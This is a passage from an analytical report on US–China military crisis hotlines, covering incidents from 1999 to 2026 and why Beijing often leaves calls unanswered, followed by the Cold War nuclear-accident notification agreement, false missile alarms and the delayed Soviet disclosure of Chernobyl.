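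The claim that Bush tried to call 12 times rests on Green's recollection to The Christian Science Monitor, 22 years later. Green was on Bush's Asia staff and could have known about such calls, but neither Johnson nor Prueher mentions them in their recollections of the crisis. Johnson even remembers the Chinese complaining that Washington should have handled the matter at a higher level, perhaps the president's, which would be an odd complaint if Bush had been phoning repeatedly. Green may have been counting attempts by White House staff to arrange a call, or the ambassador's 12 hours may have turned into 12 attempts by the president. Without a call log or another witness, the number is best treated as one official's memory.

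Other senior Americans did have trouble getting through. Time's *Regret May Not Be Good Enough* reported that Secretary of State Colin Powell struggled to reach anyone who mattered in Beijing. Johnson recalls that Qian Qichen, a former foreign minister who often dealt with the Americans, was travelling with Jiang in Latin America and "not available" to Powell.

The embassy was the channel that worked. Prueher negotiated in English with Zhou Wenzhong, an assistant foreign minister. As a former naval aviator, Prueher could argue about whether a slow propeller plane could have rammed a fighter. When he suspected that the ministry was not passing on his views accurately, he also went through two men close to Jiang, Liu Mingkang and Dai Bingguo. One of Jiang's aides had suggested them as contacts well before the crisis, and Prueher had already had tea with each.

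An agreement with the foreign ministry did not always bind the military. The ministry promised American officials access to the crew on the second day, but officers on Hainan kept them waiting until late on 3 April.

The two sides settled on a letter that each could describe differently. Prueher (2001), in *Letter from Ambassador Prueher to Chinese Minister of Foreign Affairs Tang*, said Washington was "very sorry" for the loss of the pilot, and "very sorry" that the EP-3 had entered Chinese airspace and landed without verbal clearance. Johnson and Prueher both later remembered the second "very sorry" as referring to a distress call the Chinese had not heard, which would have been a smaller concession. Johnson did not consider the letter an apology, but the foreign minister, Tang Jiaxuan, wrote in a memoir that China had forced the Americans to apologise.

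The crew flew home, but getting the plane back took months. Prueher says Chinese officials had privately told him that the Americans could fly it out at the end of May. Then the Pentagon took over the talks and tried a harder line, and the Chinese stopped being helpful.

### The first tests of the defence line

In March 2009 Chinese vessels surrounded a US surveillance ship in the South China Sea and demanded that it leave. Kristen Gunness, then an adviser to the head of the US Navy, told Fortune that when Washington called, "No one answered. It just rang." Officials from the two militaries spoke roughly 24 hours later, which was half the time that the 2008 agreement allows for a response.

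In December 2016 a Chinese naval vessel took an American underwater drone from the South China Sea, near the ship that operated it. The American crew radioed a request to return it. According to Freeman and McFarland, the Chinese crew acknowledged the messages and then ignored them. Nobody seems to have used the Defense Telephone Link. The two governments dealt with the incident through other official contacts, and China returned the drone after five days. The drone was unarmed and both crews knew what had happened, so it is not clear that a call between ministers would have achieved more.

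### Milley's calls, 2020

In autumn 2020, Chinese officials worried that President Donald Trump might start a military crisis with China before the November election. Participants in Track 2 talks told the Pentagon about this worry. General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, then used the Defense Telephone Link to assure his Chinese counterpart that the United States was not planning one. Milley made another reassuring call in January 2021, two days after a crowd stormed the US Capitol.

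Freeman and McFarland treat the first call as the link's main success. China took the call while it feared an attack, which is when a government should take one, according to Schelling's reasoning. But rather than call Washington itself, China let its concern reach the Americans through unofficial contacts and waited for them to call. Nobody outside the Chinese leadership can say whether Milley's words changed any plans, or whether the earlier Track 2 talks had already provided most of the reassurance.

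### Pelosi's visit and the balloon, 2022–2023

Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. China, which claims the island, responded with large military exercises around it. Freeman and McFarland report that neither Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin nor General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, could reach a Chinese counterpart.

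China then cancelled talks between regional commanders, the annual defence policy talks and the meetings under the maritime agreement. It did not formally shut the Defense Telephone Link. The maritime meetings are meant to make close encounters safer, and China stopped them when large numbers of its ships and aircraft were operating around Taiwan.

Contacts had partly recovered by the end of the year. Biden and Xi Jinping met in November and agreed to resume several dialogues, and Austin met the Chinese defence minister, Wei Fenghe, in Cambodia. Less than three months later, Wei refused Austin's call about the balloon. The Chinese defence ministry said Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere" for dialogue.

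The top American and Chinese diplomats met in Munich two weeks after the shootdown, so the governments were still in contact. But the defence ministers did not speak until April 2024, by which time Wei had left office.

| Crisis | Main line in place | Who tried | Time to an answer | What worked | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embassy bombing, 1999 | Leaders' line | Clinton, by message | More than 6 days | Call between presidents | Apology and compensation |
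| EP-3 collision, 2001 | Leaders' line | Prueher; perhaps Bush | 11–13 hours | US embassy | Letter; crew home after 11 days |
| Surveillance ship, 2009 | Defence link | Pentagon | About 24 hours | Talks between militaries | No shots |
| Underwater drone, 2016 | Defence link, apparently unused | Ship's crew, by radio | Acknowledged, then ignored | Other official contacts | Drone returned after 5 days |
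| Fear of a US attack, 2020 | Defence link | Milley | Not public | Track 2, then the link | No attack |
| Pelosi's visit, 2022 | Defence link | Austin and Milley | No answer | Presidents met in November | Exercises; suspended talks |
| Balloon, 2023 | Defence link | Austin | Refused | Diplomats met after two weeks | Long freeze in defence talks |

An American made the approach in every row, perhaps partly because most of the details come from American officials. If a Chinese officer ever called the Pentagon without success, there may be no public account of it.

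### How close did these crises come to fighting?

None of the seven crises led to an exchange of fire, and only in 2020 did a crisis line clearly help. The lines may matter less than their supporters think, or both countries may have been lucky. If each crisis had, for illustration, a 10% chance of leading to fighting, the chance of all seven ending peacefully would be 0.9⁷, or about 48%. Even with a 35% risk each time, it would be about one in twenty. The record therefore rules out only very high risks of fighting.

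In most cases the violence was over before anyone in Washington tried to call Beijing. The bombs had already hit the embassy, the EP-3 was on the ground and the balloon was in the sea. The two governments were left mainly with a dispute over blame, and staying silent can be an advantage in that sort of dispute.

The most dangerous moments of the 2001 crisis were also too short for a hotline to help. The EP-3's pilot, Shane Osborn, told The Wire China that after the collision the pilot of the other Chinese fighter got behind his plane and asked for permission to shoot it down. The controllers refused. If Osborn is right, someone in the local chain of command prevented a much larger crisis within minutes, while the two capitals still knew almost nothing.

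After that, US officials reassured themselves without Chinese help. Admiral Dennis Blair, who commanded US forces in the Pacific, told Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld that he saw none of the other intelligence signs that would accompany a planned attack. Powell insisted early on that the collision was an accident. Blair learned at a seminar years later that Beijing had meanwhile been sorting through five conflicting reports from Hainan.

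The crew's survival also helped. Osborn points out that if everyone on board had died, Americans might have believed that China had shot the plane down. The Chinese wingman would then have been the only surviving witness, and Washington would have had little reason to believe him. A trusted line would have mattered much more in that crisis than in the actual one.

Leaders can't rely on signals as a substitute for conversation, either. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a closed-door crisis simulation with American and Chinese players. The American team thought it was signalling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. A simulation is limited evidence about real crises, but these players misread each other even without real casualties or an angry public to cloud their judgement.

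### When Washington did not ask or listen

In the most damaging failure on this record, Washington disbelieved Zhou Enlai's 1950 warning about Korea. Freeman and McFarland fault the Americans for never asking Beijing whether they should take such warnings seriously. The two governments had no diplomatic relations, but the Indian ambassador who passed on the warning could have taken a question back.

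Washington did not ask Zhou, and asking might not have changed much. By Fearon's logic, he would have said that China would fight even if it wasn't true. But a question could still have drawn out useful detail, such as how far north American troops could go before China entered the war.

The two governments did better afterwards, without a hotline, because both kept attending regular talks. Their diplomats met from the 1950s until Kissinger's visit to China in 1971, although neither government recognised the other and, by some counts, President Dwight Eisenhower threatened China with nuclear weapons eight times. Freeman and McFarland say that the talks may have been little more than "structured shouting matches" but that they got credit for reducing the risk of war at several points. In June 1962, for example, the American ambassador in Warsaw assured his Chinese counterpart that Washington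 would not back an invasion of the mainland from Taiwan.

Before the 2001 collision, each side had ignored warnings from the other. Tang's memoir says China repeatedly demanded, through various channels, that the United States stop its surveillance flights, which had become more frequent and moved closer to China since mid-2000. He accuses the Americans of turning "a deaf ear". A few weeks before the collision, Blair had the defence attaché in Beijing tell the Chinese military that its pilots were flying dangerously close and that somebody would get hurt. Blair never found out whether the warning went beyond that meeting.

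These two failures probably had different causes. China's message reached people who could act on it, and they refused because they considered the flights lawful and useful. Blair says he knew from the start that the United States would not give them up. The American message may never have reached anyone who could act on it. Better communication could have fixed the second problem but not the first.

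Chinese generals did not answer American calls over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, but Biden and Xi had already spoken without settling the dispute. They talked by telephone for more than two hours on 28 July 2022, and Xi warned against playing with fire over Taiwan. Pelosi went five days later. American officials told Freeman and McFarland that it was like "watching two trains on a collision path", with each side convinced that it was within its rights.

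Washington has also cut contacts. After the EP-3 crew came home, Rumsfeld restricted military exchanges with China and had his staff review them case by case. In February 2023 Secretary of State Antony Blinken called off a trip to Beijing because of the balloon. Austin's unanswered request for a call came a day later, so each government had turned down a conversation the other wanted.

### Military contacts since November 2023

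Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 to restore the military talks that China had cancelled after Pelosi's visit. In September 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, head of the US Indo-Pacific Command, held a video call with General Wu Yanan, who commanded Chinese forces in the south. Calls at this level directly connect the officers who control the ships and aircraft, but this one was planned and took place at a calm time.

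Two months later the Chinese defence minister, Dong Jun, declined to meet Austin at a conference in Laos. Robertson (2024), in *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*, called it the first breakdown in a year.

In November 2025 the new US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Dong and announced that the two countries would set up military channels "to deconflict and de-escalate". Freeman and McFarland described such announcements as a ritual unlikely to have much practical effect. In May 2026 Hegseth went to Singapore for the Shangri-La Dialogue, the main gathering of Asian defence ministers. China sent a professor from its National Defense University and a retired diplomat, according to Beijing Bulletin's *China reduces its footprint at Shangri-La Dialogue* (2026).

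The mood improved in September, when Xi made a state visit to Washington and called for regular military dialogue to prevent crises (Geo News, *Xi calls for regular military dialogue with US to prevent crisis*, 2026). The two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The same list includes the planned channel for AI incidents.

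Meetings have become more frequent since then, from a low base. Washington calls the crisis communications group annual, but the session in early November was only its fourth in six years. On 13 November a reporter asked the Chinese defence ministry about rumours that the US defence secretary and the Pacific commander might soon visit China. According to Xinhua's *【双语】国防部：中美两国防务部门就各层级交流对话保持沟通协调* (2026), the spokesman neither confirmed nor denied them and said only that the two sides were coordinating on dialogues at different levels.

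The maritime agreement, the oldest of the military arrangements, is working again. Officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, reviewed the past year's record under the 2014 conduct memorandum, and discussed topics for 2027, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026).

The new US-China memorandum on preventing military incidents has moved more slowly. *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (Церковный, 2026) cites a South China Morning Post report that negotiators hoped to finish before a summit in Shenzhen, but that disagreements inside the US administration were delaying the talks. By early December, neither government had announced a signing.

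## Why has Beijing often not answered?

The equipment at the Chinese end of the defence line seems to work. Staff there answer test calls, and Bonnie Glaser, an Asia specialist at the German Marshall Fund cited by Fortune, sees no technical shortfall. Chinese and American experts have offered at least six other explanations. Most fit some crises better than others, so it helps to test them all against the same three calls: the two from General Milley that China took in October 2020 and January 2021, and the one from Defense Secretary Austin that it refused in February 2023.

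### How the two cases differed

| | Milley, October 2020 | Austin, February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom he wanted to reach | General Li Zuocheng, chief of the Chinese joint staff | Wei Fenghe, the defence minister |
| Why | To say that no attack on China was coming | To explain why the US had shot down a Chinese balloon |
| Speed | Call held eight days after Milley received the order to make it | Request made within hours of the shootdown |
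| Result | Li took the call | Wei refused, and his ministry gave its reasons five days later |

In *General Milley's Engagements with the People's Liberation Army Leaders*, Milley told Congress that calls to Li took "days if not weeks" to arrange. His staff could reach the Chinese military only through the defence attaché's office in Beijing. Milley and Li had agreed in 2019 to speak every quarter. The Chinese side proposed 8 January for the second call, and both sides had confirmed the date before the crowd stormed the Capitol on 6 January. So these calls were closer to appointments than to emergency calls. Even so, Milley's staff asked for another one on 18 November 2020, and it seems never to have happened.

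It is also unclear how frightened Beijing was. According to Milley's timeline, Chinese scholars were alarmed from August 2020, and in mid-October the Chinese military accused the United States of preparing to attack Chinese interests in the South China Sea. A Chinese military source told the South China Morning Post that the armed forces had worried about American attempts to goad them into retaliating. But on 29 October, the day before Milley's call, a Chinese spokesman announced that the US defence secretary, Mark Esper, had already denied any such plan (Global Times, *China, US hold military talks for crisis communication; 'October Surprise' a rumor*, 2020). The Washington Times (2021) suggests that this undermines Milley's claim of a crisis.

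The announcement shows that the reassurance had arrived by another route. The earlier fear may still have been real, and Chinese officials may have wanted to hear the same thing from the top American general. But Milley was answering questions from Congress about the calls and had reason to stress the danger. The circumstances in 2020 and 2023 differed in so many ways that comparing them can count against an explanation more easily than it can confirm one.

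### Do hotlines protect American patrols?

One Chinese objection is that hotlines encourage more American patrols. Freeman and McFarland sum this up as "seatbelts for speeders". A Chinese analyst told Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention organisation, "Don't come, and then it will be safe." Others pointed out that Chinese forces rarely operate near the United States, so they have less use for the protection hotlines offer.

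*Why the U.S. and Chinese Militaries Aren't Talking Much Anymore* (Haenle, 2021) reports that some Chinese scholars also think operational talks endorse the American presence. Defence ministry spokesman Tan Kefei said that year that Washington should not claim to want a hotline while it kept adding forces in the region.

This objection doesn't fit either case very well. In 2020 China took a calming call even though it would make American operations near China safer. In 2023 the intruding craft was Chinese and had flown over the United States, so talking to Austin would not have made American patrols safer. Chinese leaders may still have thought that Austin wanted to use the call to avoid the consequences of the shootdown, but that is a dispute about blame rather than the safety of patrols.

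The objection better explains why China resists detailed safety rules in peacetime. Crisis Group finds that Beijing attends the maritime safety meetings because it doesn't want a serious accident, but spends much of the time protesting the American presence.

### Silence as pressure

Some Chinese writers say openly that silence can be deliberate. Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC's Selective Use of Military Hotlines* quotes Wang Xue of Nanjing University, who writes that China "deliberately refuses calls and delays communication" to show resolve and apply pressure. Wang adds that the purpose is to prevent accidental escalation, the reverse of how American officials see it. Wang's reasoning is presumably that a rival who can't count on a quick call will take fewer risks.

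The 2020 Chinese military textbook *Science of Military Strategy* advises officers to "carefully design the way, channel, timing, and degree of information release". Morris and Marcrum (2022), in *Another "Hotline" with China Isn't the Answer*, interpret this as part of a strategy of stalling until Beijing has the most leverage. The passage they quote only calls for enough openness to manage a crisis while hiding some intentions, which most general staffs would probably accept. But the same chapter recommends military coercion and even small battles to stop a larger war, so Morris and Marcrum's suspicion has some basis.

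China's stated reasons in 2023 fit this explanation well. Besides complaining about the atmosphere, Tan described the balloon as a civilian airship and called the attack on it irresponsible, according to Mo's *China rejects US call for phone talks* (2023). He objected to what Washington had done and did not criticise hotlines in general. Washington did not apologise, if that is what Beijing hoped to achieve by refusing to talk.

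In 2020, Beijing seems to have cared more about reassurance than pressure, at least on the top-level line. On 14 December, the Chinese military stayed away from a maritime safety meeting after a dispute over the agenda, but seventeen days later it asked for a call with Milley. Officials were apparently choosing which conversations to refuse, and they chose one they could miss with little short-term harm to themselves.

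### Who is allowed to speak?

Even an official who wants to answer may need permission. In an interview published as *China* (Mishra, 2024), Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy expert at the Carnegie Endowment, says defence hotline messages reportedly go first to a telecommunications directorate in Zhongnanhai, the leadership compound in Beijing. The directorate decides which military office should receive them. Morris and Marcrum say that officers can talk to foreign militaries only after Communist Party leaders have approved what they will say.

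China's leaders may also lack the facts. The Quincy Institute's *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis*, a manual for American officials, describes separate intelligence systems that share information poorly and junior officers who delay reporting bad news. Freeman and McFarland add that a lower-ranking official who talks directly to foreigners risks being accused of working under foreign influence. Such an official can protect their career by promising to "check" with the leadership and then not calling back.

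The need for permission fits the slow success of 2020, when officials had days to prepare. It could also explain why Wei did not talk to Austin on the day of the shootdown. But it can't explain the ministry's statement five days later. By then Chinese officials had agreed to refuse the call.

China can also delegate when it wants to. The Jamestown Foundation reports at least six hotlines between Chinese and Indian units along their disputed border, where battalion and brigade commanders can talk immediately. But defence ministry calls go through separate stages of notification, agreement and scheduling. The two armies have fought along that border, so friendly relations can't explain the difference. Perhaps the party is more comfortable letting an officer discuss a local scuffle than a minister discuss relations with Washington.

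Unwillingness and lack of capacity need different remedies. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Chinese leaders are willing to talk in 30% of incidents and that, when they are, officials can clear a reply within a day 20% of the time. The chance of a reply within a day is then 6%. Approving some kinds of reply in advance might raise the 20% to 80%, which would raise the chance of a reply to 24%. Making leaders always willing without changing the approval process would raise it only to 20%. After a week, officials would probably have cleared a reply anyway, so advance approval would add little and willingness would matter much more.

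### Weakness, secrecy and root causes

Hu Bo of Peking University argues that China can't safely be as open about its forces as the Americans and Soviets were, because their militaries were roughly balanced, whereas China's is weaker than America's. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University argues that Beijing puts building up its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons ahead of reassurance, and relies on secrecy to protect that ability. Both arguments come from Freeman and McFarland's article.

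China may have wanted to avoid Austin's questions about the balloon in 2023 to protect secrets, but Wei could have taken the call and revealed nothing. Li gave little away in 2020 because he mostly needed to listen. More importantly, China was the weaker side in both years, so weakness alone can't explain why it took one call and refused the other.

Haenle found in 2021 that some of the Chinese generals and scholars who were most confident in the country's new missiles were also putting more emphasis on deterrence and less on talking, partly because uncertainty about China's intentions might keep Americans cautious. This suggests that weakness isn't the main obstacle, since China should then become more open as its forces improve. Hu Bo doesn't think weakness rules out hotlines, and has called for one between American and Chinese regional commands.

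Other Chinese writers think hotlines deal with the wrong problem. Hu Yumin and Ma Yingjie, of China's National Defense University, argue that such measures can't resolve the "deeper or more fundamental contradictions" between two countries. For Beijing these include American military activity near China and support for Taiwan. Commenting on remarks by the foreign minister, Qin Gang, China Daily wrote in 2023 that no guardrails could keep relations on track unless Washington curbed its containment policy.

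A preference for settling the larger disputes first may explain why military talks stay frozen for months, but it explains less well why China would refuse one call. China took Milley's call in October 2020, although American policy on those disputes had not changed. In 2023 the ministry's complaint about atmosphere resembled the argument about root causes, but it concerned a single act by the United States.

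### Did Beijing see a crisis?

Freeman and McFarland think the two governments may disagree about what counts as a crisis. That would explain why Beijing welcomed a call when it feared an attack, but not when the balloon was already in the sea. A commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, argues that Beijing was slow to share information while the balloon was still flying because it evidently did not think the balloon was very important.

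Asia Society's *Beijing's rejection of "guardrails" in relations with the United States* gives a more political explanation, that taking Austin's call would have meant admitting there was a crisis. If Chinese leaders didn't believe there was one because they had misjudged how strongly Americans felt, an early warning from Washington might have helped, but if they understood and refused to admit it, a warning might have made them more stubborn.

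This explanation fits the two cases best of the six, but it can easily become circular. If the only evidence that Beijing saw no crisis is its refusal to talk, that refusal can't also be evidence for the explanation. There is separate evidence of Chinese fear in 2020, including the warnings that scholars and officers gave before the call, but much less evidence of what the leadership thought in 2023.

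The Jamestown Foundation goes further, suggesting that American planners treat Chinese silence as a sign that Beijing sees no immediate threat of escalation. That rule could be dangerous. Chinese commanders ignored American calls in August 2022 while their forces were holding huge exercises around Taiwan. They may have been confident that they could control the situation, but an accident could still have happened.

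A Track 2 exercise described by Crisis Group shows how easily the other side can misread even an incomplete answer. In the scenario, Chinese forces had accidentally shot down an American reconnaissance plane, but the organisers told only the Chinese team that it was an accident. Although the players had a working channel and were willing to use it, the Chinese players gave few details in their first call, and the Americans suspected them of hiding a deliberate attack. The Chinese players had assumed that the Americans already knew it was an accident, and explained as soon as someone asked them directly.

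### Who gains from publicising an unanswered call?

The online magazine Domino Theory argues that American complaints about hotlines may be a way to pressure Beijing. It points out that the complaints are inconsistent. In 2020, American military sources warned that China might encourage the United States to depend on hotlines and then stop answering in a crisis. In 2021, the White House's senior Asia official, Kurt Campbell, complained that China was already ignoring them. Later that year, *The New York Times* reported that there was no nuclear hotline to Beijing.

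Domino Theory accepts that these accounts could be about different lines, so they are weak evidence of a coordinated campaign. But even unplanned publicity can make the choice harder for a Chinese minister who expects the Pentagon to announce every request, because taking the call may look like giving in. After the balloon incident, Global Times (2023) reported China's refusal as a firm response to American "hype".

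Both governments use private contacts to send public messages. Beijing announced Esper's reassurance before Milley had spoken to Li, and added a demand that American actions match American words. In 2023 Ely Ratner, a senior Pentagon official, told senators that China opened and closed channels to show whether it was pleased with Washington. He may be right, but by saying so at a public hearing he was also sending a message.

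Publicity also affects which incidents people remember as failures. The story of the phone that "just rang" comes from the 2009 surveillance ship incident, but Haenle, who was working on China at the White House, remembers that direct talks with the Chinese military helped resolve the incident.

### Would a written message get through?

Morris and Marcrum doubt that any new hotline would help. They want Washington to accept that Beijing uses communication to bargain, improve coordination among US agencies, and use crisis channels to show American resolve. Better coordination would be useful whatever China does. But if Americans also used the line mainly to show resolve, Chinese officials would have even less reason to answer.

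Christian Ruhl, who asked in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) why the US–China hotline doesn't work, favours a text-only line. Freeman and McFarland explain that the receiving side could then acknowledge a message without formally replying. A junior official could confirm its arrival without committing anyone to anything, and the leadership would have time to decide what to say. No Chinese officer would have to improvise in a live conversation with an American.

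The Moscow hotline offers some support for this. Soviet leaders also made decisions collectively and often slowly, and they used a text line during the 1967 war. Text can therefore suit a centralised government, although the Soviet leaders wanted to communicate at the time.

Text would also have had an advantage in 2023, when Austin could not explain anything to Wei unless Wei agreed to talk. With a text line, Austin could have sent the explanation immediately, and officials in Beijing could have read it even if they never replied, though they might have dismissed it.

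The receipt is less useful. If a machine sends it, the sender of the message learns only that the message arrived. If an official has to send it, they may need permission, and withholding it becomes another way to protest. A standing order to acknowledge every message would solve most of these problems. But the 2016 drone seizure showed that a receipt can confirm that a message arrived without telling the sender what the other side will do.

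A short list of facts that each side could send without seeking approval each time might help more. *Avoiding the Abyss* (Swaine 2024) describes a proposal from unofficial talks for the two militaries to exchange the time, place, nature and casualties of any incident at sea or in the air. If leaders approved the list in advance, duty officers could send these facts while politicians were still disputing who was to blame. The border hotlines with India suggest that China will sometimes give officers this kind of freedom, but there is no evidence yet that it would do so with the United States.

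Regional commands would be a natural place to send such messages. Swaine suggests a permanently staffed link between the US Indo-Pacific Command and either China's joint staff or its regional commands. Zhao says this could let regional headquarters talk without going through the central party bureaucracy. That would save time only if Chinese commanders had authority to answer without first asking Beijing.

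### Two sets of talks and trusted go-betweens

American officials mainly want to manage crises once they start, whereas Chinese officials want to discuss the policies they think cause them. To address this dispute over root causes, Swaine also proposes two connected sets of talks. Senior civilian and military officials would discuss policy and prevention, while defence officials, with some civilians, would work on ways to manage a crisis. Some people would attend both, and the leaders of the two groups would occasionally meet.

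This would give Beijing somewhere to raise its complaints about patrols and Taiwan without taking over every meeting on safety. The two governments tried something similar in 2005, when they created a separate policy dialogue so that the maritime meetings could concentrate on safety. Crisis Group reports that arguments over the maritime agenda continued, and that one stopped the meeting in December 2020. Swaine's version would be more senior and better connected, but the earlier attempt suggests that Beijing wants changes in American policy, and that a place to ask for them may not be enough.

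For the crisis itself, Swaine proposes that each leadership appoint a group of trained crisis managers. They would advise their own leaders and help run a joint working group of experts and former officials, who could rehearse crises together. Swaine also proposes a "non-conversation" channel, in which two people who know each other well and whose governments trust them could explain what a public signal meant without making commitments. The channel could help with misreadings like the one in the shootdown exercise, and it would give an American official a contact who was expecting the call.

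Former officials from both countries recommended trusted contacts of this kind in unofficial talks between 2006 and 2019. Ambassador Prueher used two men close to Jiang this way in 2001, but that shows only that such contacts worked under an earlier leader. The Quincy Institute's manual, which draws on Swaine's project and is current to August 2026, warns that Xi's purges have made officials less willing to risk their positions by taking a visible role in a negotiation. A purge can also remove a trusted contact. In 2024 Swaine acknowledged that none of these mechanisms existed officially, and that the joint working group would be hard to set up.

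### Channels that are not worth cutting

Freeman and McFarland want channels that Beijing would have little reason to suspend. One idea is regular, low-profile meetings between designated American and Chinese officials, like the ambassadors' talks of the 1950s and 1960s. Another is a nonpartisan American coordinator, attached to the National Security Council, who would stay in place when presidents changed. Chinese officials would then know whom to contact, and might already have worked with that person for years.

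Zhao gives some reason to think private meetings would help. He says China usually prefers direct, private, bilateral communication when it is genuinely worried about escalation, and uses multilateral meetings more for publicity. In the early 1970s, before it had regular direct contact with Washington, China sent messages through Pakistan and Romania. A quiet channel would also let officials talk without appearing to abandon a public protest.

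The ambassadors' talks are encouraging because they survived years of hostility, but they were nearly the only official contact the two countries had. Suspending one of today's many dialogues gives up much less contact. The maritime meetings were supposed to be technical and protected from politics, but China has still cancelled them. If a quiet channel became important enough to help in a crisis, it might also become worth suspending. The American coordinator would at least reduce turnover in Washington, whatever happened in Beijing.

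### What Track 2 can do

Track 2 participants don't need to wait for an official position, so they can pass on worries that officials are unwilling or afraid to express. In 2020 this helped Chinese fears of an attack reach the Pentagon.

Track 2 may also have helped in November 2023, when retired American officers visited Beijing for talks with retired Chinese officers. The Wire China (2024) reports that Pentagon and White House officials asked the Americans to sound out the Chinese side a week before Biden met Xi. The presidents then agreed to restore military talks. The visitors may have made Washington more confident about what Beijing would accept, but the two governments were already preparing the summit, so nobody can say how much difference the visit made.

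Swaine disagrees with critics who say that Track 2 participants simply repeat their governments' positions. After more than 15 years of such meetings, he says that participants sometimes depart from official policy and reveal disagreements among officials. Swaine ran many of these dialogues, and Freeman and McFarland worked at the US Institute of Peace, which supported such exchanges until it closed. All three know the subject well, but they also have reasons to think the work was valuable.

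The 2020 case is still the best evidence for any of these alternatives, because an unofficial warning reached the Pentagon and an official reassurance followed. But the process took weeks, and the Chinese participants wanted to tell Washington something. After a collision, a retired general might be able to phone an old acquaintance within the hour, but the acquaintance might know nothing about the collision and have no authority to ask.

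## Have states warned each other about accidents and cyber operations?

Both governments know when their aircraft collide, but after a reactor explosion or a false missile alarm, one government may have nearly all the facts. Those facts may make it look incompetent, and it has to decide whether to tell a rival that might never find out. A government whose AI system had malfunctioned could face much the same choice.

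### The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents

On 30 September 1971, the day they agreed to put the hotline on satellites, Washington and Moscow also signed an agreement about nuclear accidents. The text, in U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*, requires each side to notify the other in three situations:

- An accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident might detonate a nuclear weapon. The weapon's owner must also try to make it harmless or destroy it.
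- A missile warning system detects unidentified objects, or there are signs of interference with the system or its communications.
- A government plans to launch a missile beyond its own territory in the direction of the other country.

For other unexplained nuclear incidents, each side promises only to act in a way that makes misinterpretation less likely. It may send or request information if it sees a need. Urgent messages go mainly over the hotline.

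The duty to report an incident or a strange radar signal applies only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war, and the government that the report could embarrass makes that judgement. A navy that damages a warhead can therefore decide that nobody would mistake the accident for an attack, and stay silent without clearly breaking the agreement.

In 1976 the two governments added a protocol that gave each kind of emergency a short code. The protocol may have stayed entirely secret until 2013, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). The U.S. Department of Defense's *Communications Between the US and USSR in Time of Crisis* (1977) contains the text.

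| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ATOM 111 | An accident or unauthorised act might detonate a nuclear weapon |
| ATOM 222 | Our warning systems have detected unidentified objects; please clarify |
| ATOM 333 | We have detected interference with our warning systems; please clarify |
| ATOM 444 | One of our missiles, with no nuclear warhead, has gone off course |
| ATOM 555 | We have detected an unexplained nuclear incident; please clarify |
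| ATOM 666 | We have had an unexplained nuclear incident and don't want you to misread it |

The codes probably saved more time on translation than on typing. The full text that ATOM 222 stands for is about 70 words, and a hotline teleprinter could print it in little more than a minute. But the Pentagon estimated that translating an official message took about ten minutes, and with the codes both sides already had the text.

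Even a short message could arrive too late. The Pentagon thought it could get two or three sentences to Moscow within five minutes. At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, Colonel William Odom, a White House military aide, heard by phone that a warning system had detected a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon. Odom later wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". The alarm was false, but if the missile had been real, a question to Moscow would have arrived at about the time of impact.

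There is no public record of either government sending one of the codes. That is weak evidence that they never did, because presidents had kept their hotline use private, apart from the 1967 exchanges, according to the Pentagon's 1977 paper. The two governments did keep the agreement up to date. In June 1985 they signed a "common understanding" about it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Sign 2 Arms ‘Understandings’*.

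States have had accidents that might have warranted a warning. On 9 November 1979 the US–Canadian air defence command reported a Soviet missile attack, apparently because of a routine test on an overworked computer. Brzezinski was about to telephone President Carter when the warning turned out to be false, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*. When Brezhnev wrote to Washington about the danger of such errors, Pentagon officials took the letter for a propaganda ploy and drafted a harsh reply, according to Unredacted's *False Warning of a Nuclear Missile Attack on the United States* (2012).

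Soviet systems also produced false alarms. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes one from January 1978. A radar commander who was showing a visiting party official how the system worked ran the computer in training mode without telling anyone, and a warning of a simulated Chinese missile attack reached the General Staff. An army command centre called off the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In September 1983, Soviet satellites reported several American missiles because their software had misinterpreted unusual lighting.

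Podvig mentions no Soviet message to another government about either event. Soviet officers expected errors and dismissed these alarms quickly, so they may never have seen a real risk of war. In that case, the agreement didn't require them to report anything. But even if they had been more worried, asking Washington for clarification would have revealed that the Soviet warning system was unreliable. So unwillingness seems a more likely obstacle to communication than equipment, except when a warning left only a few minutes.

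### Chernobyl, 1986

The Soviet Union did not tell its neighbours about the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station until Swedish instruments had picked up the fallout.

| Moscow time | Event | Hours after the explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday 26 April, 1:23 a.m. | The reactor explodes | 0 |
| Sunday 27 April, about 2 p.m. | Authorities begin evacuating the nearby town of Pripyat | 37 |
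| Monday 28 April, about 9 a.m. | Radiation sets off an alarm at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant | 56 |
| Monday 28 April, 9 p.m. | Soviet television reads out a short statement | 68 |

Staff at Forsmark first suspected their own plant. Once they had ruled it out, the wind direction suggested a source in the Soviet Union. Swedish diplomats asked officials in Moscow, who said they had no information.

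Some Soviet officials knew very little at first. Gorbachev complained in July 1986 that "nothing was ready" and that responders didn't have enough dosimeters, which measure radiation doses, according to *Chernyaev's Notes from the Politburo Session About Chernobyl*. The full Politburo first discussed the accident on 28 April, according to RNA News' *Chernobyl Declassified Files Translated 4*.

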